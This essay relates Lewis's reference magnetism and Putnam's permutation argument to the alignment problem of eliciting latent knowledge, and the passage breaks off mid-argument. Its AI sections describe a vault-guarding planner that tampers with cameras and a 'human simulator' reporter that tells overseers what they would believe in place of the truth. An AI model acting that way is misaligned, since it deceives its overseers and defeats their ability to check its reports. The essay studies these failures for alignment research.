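# Reference magnetism and natural abstractions as ways to fix which model variable a human concept refers to

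## What it means to find a human concept in a machine's model

Reference magnetism is the view in philosophy of language that how speakers use a word and how well each candidate referent marks real sameness and difference in the world together determine what the word refers to. For example, "diamond" refers to a certain kind of crystal partly because that kind exists whether or not anyone has named it. David Lewis proposed the idea in the early 1980s in reply to an argument by Hilary Putnam. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a similar, later idea from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. It holds that the world has low-dimensional summaries (a few numbers that stand in for very many, as temperature does for the motion of molecules) that humans use and a wide variety of other learners also come to use.

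A machine that predicts well may have many internal quantities that match a human word in every case people have checked but differ from one another in other cases. Anyone who wants to ask the machine a question using that word needs to know which quantity it refers to. Reference magnetism and natural abstractions both bear on this practical problem.

### The diamond in the vault

The best-known illustration comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI alignment theory. An owner keeps a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators, which can combine in complicated ways to stop thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators, and so trains an AI system to do it. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence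 of actions, and predicts the video that will follow. Another part, the planner, searches over many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to a human judge, or to a model trained to imitate one.

The judge sees only video, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or makes the camera show a false picture, leads to footage just as reassuring as a plan that keeps the diamond in place. More cameras would help for a while, but a strong enough planner may find ways around those too. However, the predictor predicted the reassuring footage correctly. If the camera still shows a diamond because someone has tampered with it, the computation behind that prediction must include the tampering somewhere. The owner would therefore like to ask the machine directly whether the diamond is still there.

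An observable is a quantity that a model learns to predict, such as a video frame. A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a model doesn't observe directly but uses to explain the observables, such as the position of the diamond. Whether something is latent depends on who is looking. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of Neptune in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Astronomers inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it stayed latent until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. In the vault case, the relevant quantities are those that are latent for the person asking.

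An ontology is the set of objects, properties and variables that a person or model uses to represent the world. The owner's ontology contains diamonds, robbers and rooms, which the predictor's may lack. In one example from the 2021 report, the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a separate variable for what is at each point in space. Translation is easy in this case, because one can search the points for the diamond and look up which of the human's values covers that location. Christiano and colleagues worry far more about messy mismatches, where the predictor's variables correspond to nothing a person would recognise as an abstraction.

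### Two reporters with the same training record

The owner adds a reporter, a component trained to answer human questions from the predictor's internal state. The owner trains it on cases that people can judge with confidence, such as ones where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is clumsy and obvious. The owner hopes that a reporter that learns to answer the easy questions will also answer the hard ones correctly.

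Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both pass this training. The direct translator answers with what the predictor represents as true. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, works out what a human who saw them would believe, and answers with that.

Training cannot distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Let *t* be the answer according to the predictor and *h* be the answer a human observer would give. The direct translator outputs *t*, and the human simulator outputs *h*. The label is *h*, because a human wrote it. If the training set contains only cases in which neither the human nor the predictor is mistaken, *h* always equals *t*, so both reporters match every label and have the same loss (the error score that training reduces). They differ only where *h* and *t* differ, and those are the cases for which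 the owner wanted a reporter.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | A diamond | No | Yes |

In the top and bottom rows, the footage is identical and only the direct translator changes its answer. Several entrants in a prize contest on the problem tried to exploit this contrast by rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the idea and a reply to it. A bad reporter can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick a story consistent with the footage, so that its answers vary as required but have no connection with the diamond.

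A preference for simple reporters looks more promising, but it favors the direct translator only while the translator's dictionary is simpler than the human simulator's model of human reasoning. The dictionary grows with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues show this with the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that evolves by fixed rules. The humans in their example see only the total number of live cells in large blocks, and they talk about objects such as a thing of size five that moves diagonally. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for every such object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The human simulator has to store only how the objects behave, so its length grows more slowly, and it can be the simpler of the two once the objects are large enough.

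Simplicity of this sort is a property of the rule that maps the machine's variables to the human's words, not of the things those words refer to. A referent that is natural in Lewis's sense may therefore still need a very long rule to pick it out of a particular machine.

### The question about reference

The description of the direct translator assumed that there is a right way to translate. Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that they have "no precise way to specify what these functions should do", referring to the functions that translate the predictor's variables into the human's. Their rough picture is that both sets of variables correspond to parts of reality, and that translation goes from one set to the other by way of reality. This works if the human's word already has a definite counterpart in reality, but whether it does is the question here.

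Suppose the predictor has one variable for whether this particular crystal is in the room, another for whether a crystal with exactly the same arrangement of atoms is in the room, and a third for whether the room contains something that would pass every test the owner knows of. The three agree in every case anyone has checked, so the owner has never had reason to tell them apart and may have no settled view about which one the question was about. When several variables fit all of the human's usage, does anything in the world make one of them the referent?

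The human simulator's variable, "an observer would believe that the diamond is there", is a weaker candidate than these. People readily say that a diamond can be gone while everyone thinks it is safe, so usage as a whole counts against that variable even though the training labels do not. Some of the ambiguity in the vault example arises because labels are only a small sample of how people use a word. The harder cases for a theory of reference are those that would remain ambiguous even if the machine had access to everything people say and believe.

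Two related problems are distinct from this one. Engineers may be unable to find the right variable inside a network, even when everyone agrees which variable it is, because it may be a very complicated function of the network's internal numbers. A system may also contain the right variable in a form engineers could find, but still give an answer that doesn't match it when asked.

Friedl and colleagues deal with the last of these. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives the value to which the system itself assigns the highest probability. They show that in suitable environments, a system that is capable enough and has enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, which suggests rewarding true answers as a way to get honest ones. Their main theorem shows that this may fail even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. If the evaluator would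 make mistakes in other circumstances, and the training method does not favor any particular one of the systems that perform optimally in training, the method may produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern the system can learn, every system that performs optimally under all circumstances is a simulator of the evaluator.

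The theorem about the perfect evaluator establishes that a risk exists but not how large it is, since a real training method may well favour some systems over others. More importantly here, Friedl and colleagues openly assume in their model that the developers and the system share one set of variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. Honesty is therefore hard to secure even when it is clear what each question refers to, so a complete theory of reference would not solve their problem.

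### Which answers count as correct

Christiano and colleagues avoid most of the philosophical difficulty by counting a reporter as having failed only when the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows that it is wrong. They call this restricted problem the "narrow" version. They accept that a model understands the question if it can predict how people would answer more or less any hypothetical question about the terms. The clearest sign that it knows its answer is wrong is that it correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. A reporter fails if it misses a thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake, which is a central case of robbery. They set aside border cases, such as someone replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time with fresh carbon atoms over many years.

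In several border cases, we can ask how a thing came about instead of what it is. Suppose an AI builds a strawberry from scratch. There may be no clear answer to whether it counts as a strawberry, but it would be false to say that someone picked it from a plant. Or suppose someone secretly replaces a chair with a lookalike, even piece by piece within a minute. People may argue over whether it is the same chair, but it would be false to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

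In the most revealing example from Christiano and colleagues, the human overseers believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI's model contains viruses. Ten people fall ill after a party. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real lies behind the pattern that the overseers use the word to explain. If someone had instead poisoned the guests one by one, the same pattern would have been a coincidence, and the AI should not attribute it to miasma. They would never treat such a case as a decisive failure, because the human concept is too poor to support unambiguous statements. Still, their preferred answer uses a division in the world to settle how a word applies when its speakers' own account of it is wrong, which is close in spirit to Lewis's proposal.

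The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, extends the appeal to causes by proposing to find the normal reason a diamond keeps appearing on camera, then check whether the same reason applies in a new case. Normally the image is steady because light reflects from an arrangement of atoms that is stable under small disturbances. A replica correct to the last atom would fail this check, since the arrangement survived a huge disturbance only because somebody engineered the outcome. The test can therefore distinguish "this very crystal" from "a crystal with this arrangement of atoms", which no photograph could do. But it depends on a definition of "explanation" that the group did not yet have. John Wentworth, the main developer of the natural abstraction hypothesis, later gave his own analysis of the same vault.

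The narrow version reduces the problem of reference but doesn't remove it. Calling an answer unambiguously wrong assumes that the word has a definite referent at least in central cases, and Putnam's argument is a reason to doubt even that.

### Fit, tie-breaking and trumping

Fit is how well a candidate referent matches what speakers say and believe using the word. Naturalness can help determine the referent in two ways. It can break ties between candidates that fit equally well, or it can trump fit, so that the word refers to a more natural candidate even though another fits better.

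To see the difference, suppose that jewellers in some town have called a thousand stones "diamond", and that all of them are carbon crystals and pass the jewellers' test. "Carbon crystal of this structure" and "stone that passes the test" then fit the jewellers' verdicts equally well. If "diamond" refers to the crystal because the crystal is the more natural kind, naturalness has broken a tie. Now suppose instead that ten of the thousand are imitations that passed the test. "Stone that passes the test" still fits every verdict, but "carbon crystal" fits only 990. If "diamond" still refers to the crystal, and nothing else the jewellers say or believe compensates for the ten mismatches, naturalness has trumped fit.

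Philosophers disagree about how much naturalness counts in fixing what a word refers to. In the post *Reference Magnetism*, Schwarz (2004) sorted the positions by strength. Under weak magnetism, naturalness only decides among candidates that the facts about use leave open. Under intermediate magnetism, the referent is the candidate with the best balance of use and naturalness, so it can be a much more natural candidate that fits use somewhat worse. Under strong magnetism, naturalness always overrides use. In the discussion below the post, Schwarz read Lewis's paper "Putnam's Paradox" as stating the intermediate position.

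The same distinction applies to the reporters. When every label is correct, the direct translator and the human simulator match the labels equally well, so a tie-breaker in favour of the direct translator would be enough. When the labels contain the human's own mistakes, the human simulator matches them better because it reproduces those mistakes. If fit means only matching the labels, naturalness must then override fit to select the direct translator. If fit also includes people's belief that they sometimes mislabel things, the two could tie again, or the direct translator could even fit better.

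### Independence and entropy, with a coin

The mathematics developed from the natural abstraction hypothesis uses a few ideas from probability, including independence. Two quantities are independent when learning one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. The probability of both outcomes together is then the product of their separate probabilities. For example, two flips of a fair coin both land heads with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

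Now take a bag with two coins in it, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it twice. Each flip on its own has an even chance of heads. But the probability of two heads is ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41, well above 1/4, so the flips are not independent. The first flip gives a clue to which coin is in play, and through that a clue to the second. If an onlooker already knows which coin it is, the first flip adds nothing: for the coin that favours heads, the probability of two heads is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, a plain product again. The flips are conditionally independent given the coin. With X₁ and X₂ for the flips and Λ for the identity of the coin,

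P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ),

where the bar means "given". The flips play the part of observables here, and the identity of the coin is a latent that explains why they go together.

Entropy measures the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a flip with a 90% chance of heads has about 0.47 bits, and a flip of a two-headed coin has 0 bits. Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The identity Λ of the coin from the bag has an entropy of 1 bit before any flip, and about 0.47 bits remain after the first flip, X₁. If the bag had held a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, one flip would have identified the coin, so H(Λ | X₁) would be zero. When H(Y | X) is zero, Y is a function of X, so anyone who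 knows X can work out Y without error.

In the vault, the human simulator's answer is a function of the video and the actions, so its entropy given those two is zero. But if the diamond is gone in one out of every hundred cases with the same actions and the same reassuring video, about 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain about whether the diamond is there, even given both.

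## 1977 to 1984: Putnam's argument and Lewis's appeal to natural joints

Putnam's argument casts doubt on whether any word, including "diamond", has a definite referent. He published it in 1977 and restated it in a 1980 paper and a 1981 book. He was arguing against realism, the view that the world is as it is regardless of what anyone thinks about it. Realism implies that a theory could pass every possible test and still be false, and Putnam concluded that this was impossible.

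In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) found this conclusion incredible. He treated the argument like a proof that there are no people, holding that it must contain a mistake and that finding the mistake should teach us something. The version below is Lewis's own restatement, and he warned that he was unsure how well he understood Putnam.

### From a single name to a whole language

Suppose a detective introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" by saying that Jack the Ripper did certain things. He is both guessing that somebody did them all and naming that person. If exactly one person did them all, the name refers to that person. If nobody did, it may refer to whoever comes closest. The detective can also introduce names for two murderers together, by describing what each did and how they are related.

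Lewis thought that this account, suitably refined, was a large part of the truth about reference. But it explains new words by means of old ones, and the old ones need referents too. One possible solution, which Lewis called global descriptivism, is to introduce the entire vocabulary at once. On this view, the right assignment of referents is whichever one makes the speakers' total theory (everything they believe) true. An assignment gives each name an object and each predicate (a word such as "cat" or "purrs") the set of things it is true of.

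The trouble is that far too many assignments make the theory true.

### Four objects and two predicates

To see why, suppose the world contains four objects, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the language has two predicates, "cat" and "purrs", along with logical words such as "not", "and", "some", "every" and "is identical to". On the ordinary assignment, "cat" is true of *a* and *b*, and "purrs" is true of *a* alone. The speakers believe every true sentence of this language, including "exactly two things are cats", "some cat purrs", "some cat does not purr" and "whatever purrs is a cat".

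Now suppose we swap *a* with *c* and *b* with *d*, and reinterpret each predicate so that if it was true of an object, it is now true of the object swapped with it. "Cat" is now true of *c* and *d*, and "purrs" is true of *c*. There are still exactly two cats, one of which purrs, and nothing else purrs. Every sentence keeps its truth value, because the logical words concern only how many objects fall under which predicates, and the swap doesn't change those numbers.

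Four objects have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 permutations, including the one that leaves every object in place. Neither predicate was true of *c* or *d*, so the new assignment depends only on where *a* and *b* go. There are four places for *a* and then three for *b*, which makes 12 distinct assignments, each produced by two permutations. "Cat" can therefore be true of any of the six pairs of objects, and "purrs" of either member of that pair.

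Each predicate could be true of any of 16 sets of objects, so there are 256 possible assignments, and 244 of them make some sentence of the speakers' theory false. But the remaining 12 are available in any world of four objects. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* were four stones, the sentence "some cat purrs" would still be true on all 12. If the right assignment is whichever one makes the theory true, these speakers can be wrong only about how many things there are.

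Adding names doesn't help, because each permutation also applies to what the names refer to. If the language had a name for *c*, all 24 permutations would give different assignments, but every sentence would keep its truth value.

The general argument works the same way. Any consistent theory is true of some structure, meaning a collection of objects with properties and relations. If the world contains enough things, one can copy the structure's pattern onto them and interpret the theory's words to match. So any consistent theory can be made true of any world with enough things, in countless ways. Putnam's presentation used a deep theorem of logic, but Lewis pointed out that the argument doesn't need one.

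The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) sets out a version of the permutation argument that applies even if an interpretation must match what would be true in other possible circumstances as well as what is actually true. Putnam defined artificial properties, being a cat\* and being a mat\*, so that in the actual world cherries are cats\* and trees are mats\*. He chose the definitions so that "a cat is on a mat" and "a cat\* is on a mat\*" have the same truth value in every possible world. Observing when people would accept the whole sentence therefore cannot show that "cat" means cats and not cats\*.

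### Newman's objection to Russell

Lewis credited the core of the argument to the mathematician Max Newman, who had used it half a century earlier against Bertrand Russell. Russell had held that we know only the structure of the unperceived world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts, and not what those parts or relations are like in themselves. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this amounts to knowing almost nothing. If a collection has the right number of things for a pattern, some relation arranges them in that pattern. So if we know only that the world has a certain structure under some relation, we know at most how many things it contains.

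Newman also considered a reply that resembles Lewis's later one. Russell might say that only "real" relations count, not ones made up by listing pairs. Newman gave an example with four objects, *a*, α, β and γ, where the wanted pattern links *a* to each of the other three and links nothing else. A list of the three pairs fits this pattern but looks made up. So Newman offered the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets", which holds between exactly the right pairs and is more than a list, though it is trivial. Excluding it would require distinguishing important relations from trivial ones, and Newman thought it absurd to count importance among the basic, unanalysable qualities of the world.

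Lewis was able to accept something close to what Newman had called absurd, partly because he was asking a different question. Newman asked what we can learn about relations we never perceive, and a distinction nobody can detect doesn't help answer that. Lewis asked what makes a word refer to one thing and not another. A distinction in the world could determine this even if the speakers had never heard of it.

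### "Just more theory"

The natural reply to Putnam is that something else must constrain reference. Perhaps "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to say "cat". If so, "cat" can't refer to cherries, however well they fit the pattern.

Putnam had a reply to any such proposal. Whoever proposes a constraint has to state it, and the statement is a piece of theory containing words such as "causes" and "refers". If it is good theory, it belongs in the speakers' total theory with everything else. But then the constraint is just more theory, and the enlarged theory is as easy to make true as the old one, because one can reinterpret "causes" along with "cat". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this was a large change, since causality had earlier seemed to tie language to reality and now became one more relation to interpret.

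Lewis replied that this confuses the constraint with the statement of it. C requires an assignment to conform to C itself, not to make the sentences about C come true. Similarly, a doorman at a bar that admits only people over eighteen checks your age, not whether some reading of the word "eighteen" would make your claim to be over eighteen true.

The owner of the vault can run into a small version of Putnam's difficulty if she tries to rule out the human simulator by adding the training question "Do you mean the actual diamond, as opposed to what an observer would believe?", with the answer "yes". A human would answer "yes", so the human simulator gives the same answer. The new question adds one more answer for the reporter to match, but it doesn't make the reporter report on the actual diamond.

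Lewis thought two things made Putnam's move seem stronger than it is. One is the way philosophical debates go. A challenger asks how words can have definite referents, and the respondent describes a constraint. The challenger then asks how the words in that description got their referents. If the respondent repeats his answer, he begs the question, and if he gives a new one, he faces the same challenge, so he can never win the debate. But his answer may still be correct, and the constraint it describes may be what gives its words definite referents.

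The other, deeper reason is that people tend to assume a theory of reference is true because we have made it true, by deciding to use words in a certain way. Lewis quoted a line from Putnam's *Models and Reality* (1980) that expresses this assumption: "We interpret our languages or nothing does." If this were right, every constraint would rest on something we say or think, and so would be more theory. Lewis took the paradox to show that the assumption is false, and that what we say and think determines neither what we refer to nor how reference gets determined.

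According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers appear to side with Lewis, and the logician Michael Resnik gave independent support in 1987. Putnam's move works only if the theory can state a counterpart to every condition that an assignment can meet. Resnik pointed out that the theory cannot do this for the condition that an assignment makes all its sentences true, because a consistent theory that can express elementary arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Igor Douven, Barry Taylor and Tim Button have since defended more sophisticated versions of Putnam's argument, and the encyclopedia leaves open whether they succeed.

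### Merrill's constraint and Lewis's revision

The reply to Putnam shows at most that a further constraint is possible, not which one holds. Many philosophers would choose causation, but Lewis did not, because he thought causal connections matter to reference mainly when speakers have them in mind. For example, a speaker may think of beeches as the trees that caused her to use the word "beech" as she does. That description is just more theory, so it cannot fix what the rest of the theory refers to.

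Lewis argued instead that what a word refers to depends partly on the things themselves. He took the idea from Gary Merrill, who had suggested in 1980 that a realist could answer Putnam this way, though Merrill said he was not a realist himself. On this view, most sets of things in the world are miscellaneous. A few have boundaries that follow real sameness and difference, or "joints" in nature, and only these are fit for words to refer to.

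Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, gave a precise statement of the simplest form of the proposal. It assumes that every property is either natural or not. A set is eligible to interpret a predicate if it contains all and only the things in the domain (everything the language is about) that share some natural property. An assignment of sets to predicates is eligible if it gives every predicate an eligible set, and the right assignments are the eligible ones that make the theory true. There may be many right assignments, one, or none. If there are none, the theory is false no matter how well it has done in tests, which Putnam had denied was possible.

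In the example, let *a* and *b* be real cats, *c* a teapot and *d* a cherry. Suppose that being a cat is a natural property, and that no natural property picks out any of the other five pairs, such as one cat and the teapot. Then "cat" must be true of *a* and *b*, which rules out 10 of the 12 assignments. The remaining two differ in which cat purrs. If purring is natural, the set containing only *a* is eligible. But the set containing only *b* may also be eligible, because *b* may be the only thing in the domain with a certain exact mass, and having that mass is a natural property. Such coincidences would be less likely with a larger world and a richer theory, because a rival set would have to fit many more sentences.

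Lewis thought that eligibility could not be all-or-nothing, because the available sharp lines admit either too few properties or too many. If only perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge, are eligible, then cats are excluded. If every property that one can define from these in finitely many steps is eligible, then cats are included, but so are so many artificial properties that Putnam's problem threatens to return. Lewis therefore made eligibility a matter of degree.

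### Silver, metal, green and grue

Lewis's ranking runs from silver things, through metal things and green things, to grue things. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for a puzzle about prediction. A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before that date. If the date is in the future, all the emeralds anyone has seen so far are both green and grue. The class of grue things is a poor candidate for reference, but it ranks far above the countless classes whose members have nothing in common.

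Individual things also differ in eligibility. Lewis compared a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of air and whatever else is a few steps behind him as he walks. The density and chemistry of matter change abruptly at Bruce's boundary, but little changes at the edge of the chunk, which also plays no distinctive part in causing anything. Bruce is therefore highly eligible and the chunk is not, because properties such as density are natural.

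Lewis, a physicalist, held that physics discovers the most natural properties: mass, charge, and the "colour" and "flavour" of quarks. Chains of definition connect other properties to these. The chains are long for cats, pencils and puddles, but would be far longer for an utterly miscellaneous class. Williams (2011) spells out the idea in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*: a property's degree of naturalness is the length of its shortest definition in perfectly natural terms.

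The ranking roughly fits this measure. A piece of silver consists of atoms with 47 protons. Defining metal requires either a list of elements or an account of how their electrons behave together. Green things reflect light of similar wavelengths for many different physical reasons. The definition of grue includes the definitions of green and blue and adds a date.

The chains of definitions can be compared only if they all start from the same properties. Let "bleen" apply to things that are blue and examined before the date, or green and not examined before it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could then define a green thing as one that is grue and examined before the date, or bleen and not examined before it, so "green" would have the longer definition in that person's language. Lewis could still say that "green" is simpler because he measured from the properties of physics, whatever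 words the speaker starts with. Decades later, philosophers still disagreed about how to measure the chains and whether Lewis meant this to be his own final account of reference.

Our words often refer to things like cats and sticks, and rarely to more eligible things like the charge of an electron. Lewis explained this by saying that the right assignment is the one that does best overall, on both eligibility and fit with what people believe. Quark flavour is highly eligible, but assigning it to the word "cat" would make nearly everything people believe about cats false.

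### When eligibility outweighs truth

The best interpretation overall balances the truth of the theory against the eligibility of the referents, and either can outweigh the other. For example, "grue" refers to the class of grue things despite that class's low eligibility, because Goodman's definition fits it so much better than any other class.

To answer Putnam, Lewis has to allow that a well-tested theory might be false, so naturalness must also sometimes outweigh fit with the theory. Breaking ties between assignments that fit equally well is enough to choose between cats and cherries in the permutation example. But suppose people wrongly believed that nitric acid never damages silver. Some artificial class that overlaps heavily with the silver things could make this sentence true, with suitable adjustments elsewhere. If naturalness only broke ties between assignments that made the whole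 theory true, "silver" would refer to some such class and the belief would be true.

The case for this view is indirect. Lewis was convinced that our words have fairly definite referents, inferred that something besides our theory must constrain them, and proposed naturalness as the constraint. He wrote that he was "inclined to favour" this proposal, and he wrote conditionally about whether he was looking in the right place. The permutations show that we need some constraint beyond the truth of the theory, but not that it has to be naturalness.

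### The same problem for thought

Lewis agreed with the objection that all this treats language as a store of theory and ignores what people do with it. Speakers' intentions and their expectations of one another surely help to settle what their words mean. He thought it would be better to explain thought first and language afterwards, but the closing section of *New Work* argues that the same problem arises for thought.

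Suppose we know everything about how evidence produces a person's inner states, how those states cause one another and how they produce behaviour. We want to say which beliefs and desires those states are. In Lewis's simplified picture, an interpretation consists of a probability distribution C over possible worlds, which represents how the person is disposed to form beliefs, and a function V, which scores how desirable each world is. After evidence E, her beliefs are the probabilities C(· | E), and she prefers whatever action has the highest expected V given those beliefs. The interpretation fits if, whatever the evidence, her resulting state would lead her to an action whose expected V is at least as high as that of any alternative.

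Two worlds count as equivalent here if the person receives the same evidence and behaves in the same way in both, even if they differ enormously in places she never sees. Fit therefore depends only on the total probability and average desirability of each group of equivalent worlds.

Take a group of two. In world 1, the unseen parts of the universe are pleasant, and in world 2 they are horrible. A sensible interpretation might give the following values:

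| | Probability C | Desirability V | C × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 (pleasant) | 0.09 | 10 | 0.9 |
| World 2 (horrible) | 0.01 | −10 | −0.1 |
| Whole group | 0.10 | average 8 | 0.8 |

Exchanging the two rows of values gives world 2 a probability of 0.09 and a desirability of 10. The totals stay the same, so the new interpretation predicts the same behaviour after the same evidence. But it describes someone who expects the unseen universe to be horrible and hopes that it is. This is the permutation argument again, with possible worlds in place of cats and cherries. Lewis admitted that his picture left out much, including changes in basic values and limits on people's logical ability, but he conjectured that adding these would not remove the problem.

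His remedy was also the same. Interpreting a person means fitting her behaviour and also presuming that she has the kinds of beliefs and desires that are reasonable for someone who has lived her life. We presume that she tends to believe that things are green rather than grue, and that she wants a long life, rather than a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case a life lasting an even number of weeks. Perverse contents like these are ineligible because they involve very unnatural properties.

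Lewis applied this to a puzzle that Saul Kripke had drawn from Wittgenstein. Let "quaddition" be an operation that gives the same results as addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever one of the numbers exceeds some bound. If someone has only ever added small numbers, nothing she has done distinguishes adding from quadding, so the puzzle is what makes it true that she intends to add. Lewis accepted the naive answer that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding means doing something different. Quaddition is less natural because its definition has an extra "or" in it. A person can intend to quadd, but only if she says or thinks something that makes addition fit badly; otherwise, she intends to add.

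On Lewis's account, part of what makes a state have a certain content is how natural that content is. He rejected the psychological reading, on which people just happen to be interested in natural properties. No study of how people or machines learn could confirm the presumption that contents are natural, because we need that presumption before we can say what any of them believe. Such studies can test the natural abstraction hypothesis, since it predicts which summaries a learner will come to use.

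### How much stays indefinite

Lewis accepted that, even with naturalness as a constraint, a word may have no single right referent when two assignments score about equally well on balance. He wrote that the terms of trade between eligibility (naturalness) and truth are vague, so nothing fixes how much falsehood a given gain in naturalness can outweigh. He regarded the resulting indeterminacy as moderate, with rival assignments that have much in common, unlike the cats and cherries in Putnam's argument.

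One of his examples comes from Hartry Field, who asked what Newton referred to by "mass". Later physicists distinguished rest mass, which is the same for every observer, from relativistic mass, which grows with speed. At the Earth's orbital speed, the two differ by only about five parts in a billion, so Newton had no reason to separate them. Field concluded that the word referred indefinitely to both. As Williams points out, physicists today usually mean rest mass, and we are inclined to say that Newton was talking about that all along. If so, something made rest mass the referent, plausibly its greater physical interest.

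The problem is harder when the candidates hardly differ in naturalness. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears people in an unfamiliar community say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean rabbit, a brief stage in the life of a rabbit, or an attached part of a rabbit. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, so pointing cannot separate them. In a footnote, Lewis conceded that rabbit-stages and undetached parts seem "only a little, if any, less eligible" than rabbits. Their boundaries follow the same joints in nature, and a short addition turns a definition of one into a definition of another. Lewis left it unclear how much indeterminacy of this kind remains, and remarked that a sensible realist will not demand perfect determinacy.

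## 2004 to 2019: How naturalness is measured and what it can override

Lewis's proposal depends on how natural each candidate is and how much poor fit a given gain in naturalness can outweigh, but he left both vague. He was aware of the first gap. In his 2019 blog post *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz quotes a letter in which Lewis explained that he had left out the details because he had no theory of the simplicity of definitions to offer.

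### Counting connectives

We can compare the lengths of definitions only if they are all in the same language. In the language that Williams attributes to Lewis, every predicate stands for a perfectly natural property, and the remaining vocabulary is mostly logical, consisting of "and", "not", "every", "is identical to" and perhaps a word for overlap. A formula defines a property if, necessarily, it is true of exactly the things that have the property. A simple way to score a property is to count the connectives (words such as "and" and "not") in its shortest definition, so a lower score means a more natural property. If having a positive charge and having a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, the property of having both has a score of 1, because its definition needs a single "and". The score of an interpretation is the sum of the scores of everything it assigns to words.

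The result depends on which predicates the language starts with, as the "grue" and "bleen" example showed, and on which logical words it starts with. The table counts the connectives in a straightforward definition of each of two properties. The count for grue takes "green", "blue" and "examined before the date" as given, so it excludes any connectives needed to define them.

| Connectives in the language | Positive charge and a mass of 1 kg | Grue |
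|---|---|---|
| "and", "or", "not" | 1 | 4 |
| "and", "not" | 1 | 7 |
| "not both" only | 3 | 4 |
| "and", plus an invented connective | 1 | 1 |

The invented connective joins three sentences and means "the second if the first, and otherwise the third". Using it, we can define a thing as grue if it is green if examined before the date, and otherwise blue. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, points out that the measure becomes trivial if the language may contain any connective at all, since one purpose-built connective can replace any amount of logical structure. He suggests that a few logical functions, such as conjunction and negation, may be objectively privileged, as natural properties are. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, takes a less ambitious view and treats it as a convention whether the basic connectives are "and" and "not"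 or just "not both". But that convention changes the gap between the two properties in the table from 6 to 1, so it could decide between two interpretations with similar scores.

Lewis started from physics because of his account of laws. He held that the laws of nature are the generalisations that follow from the best theory of the world, the one that best combines simplicity with information. But anyone can make a theory look simple by inventing a predicate F that is true of things just when the whole theory holds. The theory can then be stated as "something is F". Lewis blocked this by comparing theories only after translating them into perfectly natural terms. As Williams observes, an interpretation of a language is itself a theory of what its words refer to, so the same standard of simplicity applies to it. Eligibility then follows from a general account of good theories, and Lewis doesn't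 need to add it just to answer Putnam.

This standard suits fundamental physics better than any other subject. Measured this way, general relativity might count as simpler than the equations of population ecology merely because predators and prey take so long to define. Everyday kinds do even worse, and Williams admits he has no idea what a definition of shoes, string or sealing wax in microphysical terms would look like. If such definitions exist, they are enormous, and the ordinary interpretation of English contains thousands of them.

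### An interpretation made of numbers

The measure does help against Putnam's permutations. If the shortest definition of "cat" has *n* symbols, the obvious way to define the things swapped with cats is to add a description of the swap to that definition, which takes at least *n* + 1 symbols. Williams accepts this as an effective reply, but the swapped things might also have a shorter description that nobody has thought of. The reply also works only against interpretations that start from the ordinary one.

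He built such an interpretation with a method that the logician Leon Henkin had published in 1949. Suppose a community's whole theory consists of two sentences, "something is a dog" and "something is not a dog". First, we introduce a name for an example of each: "Fido" for a dog, and "Betsy" for something that isn't one. Next, we add sentences, avoiding contradictions, until the theory contains, for each sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. Finally, we let the names refer to any two objects, such as the numbers 0 and 1, and let "dog" be true of an object just when the theory contains the sentence "X is a dog", where X is the object's name. "Dog" is then true of 0 and false of 1, so both of the original sentences are true even though neither object is a dog.

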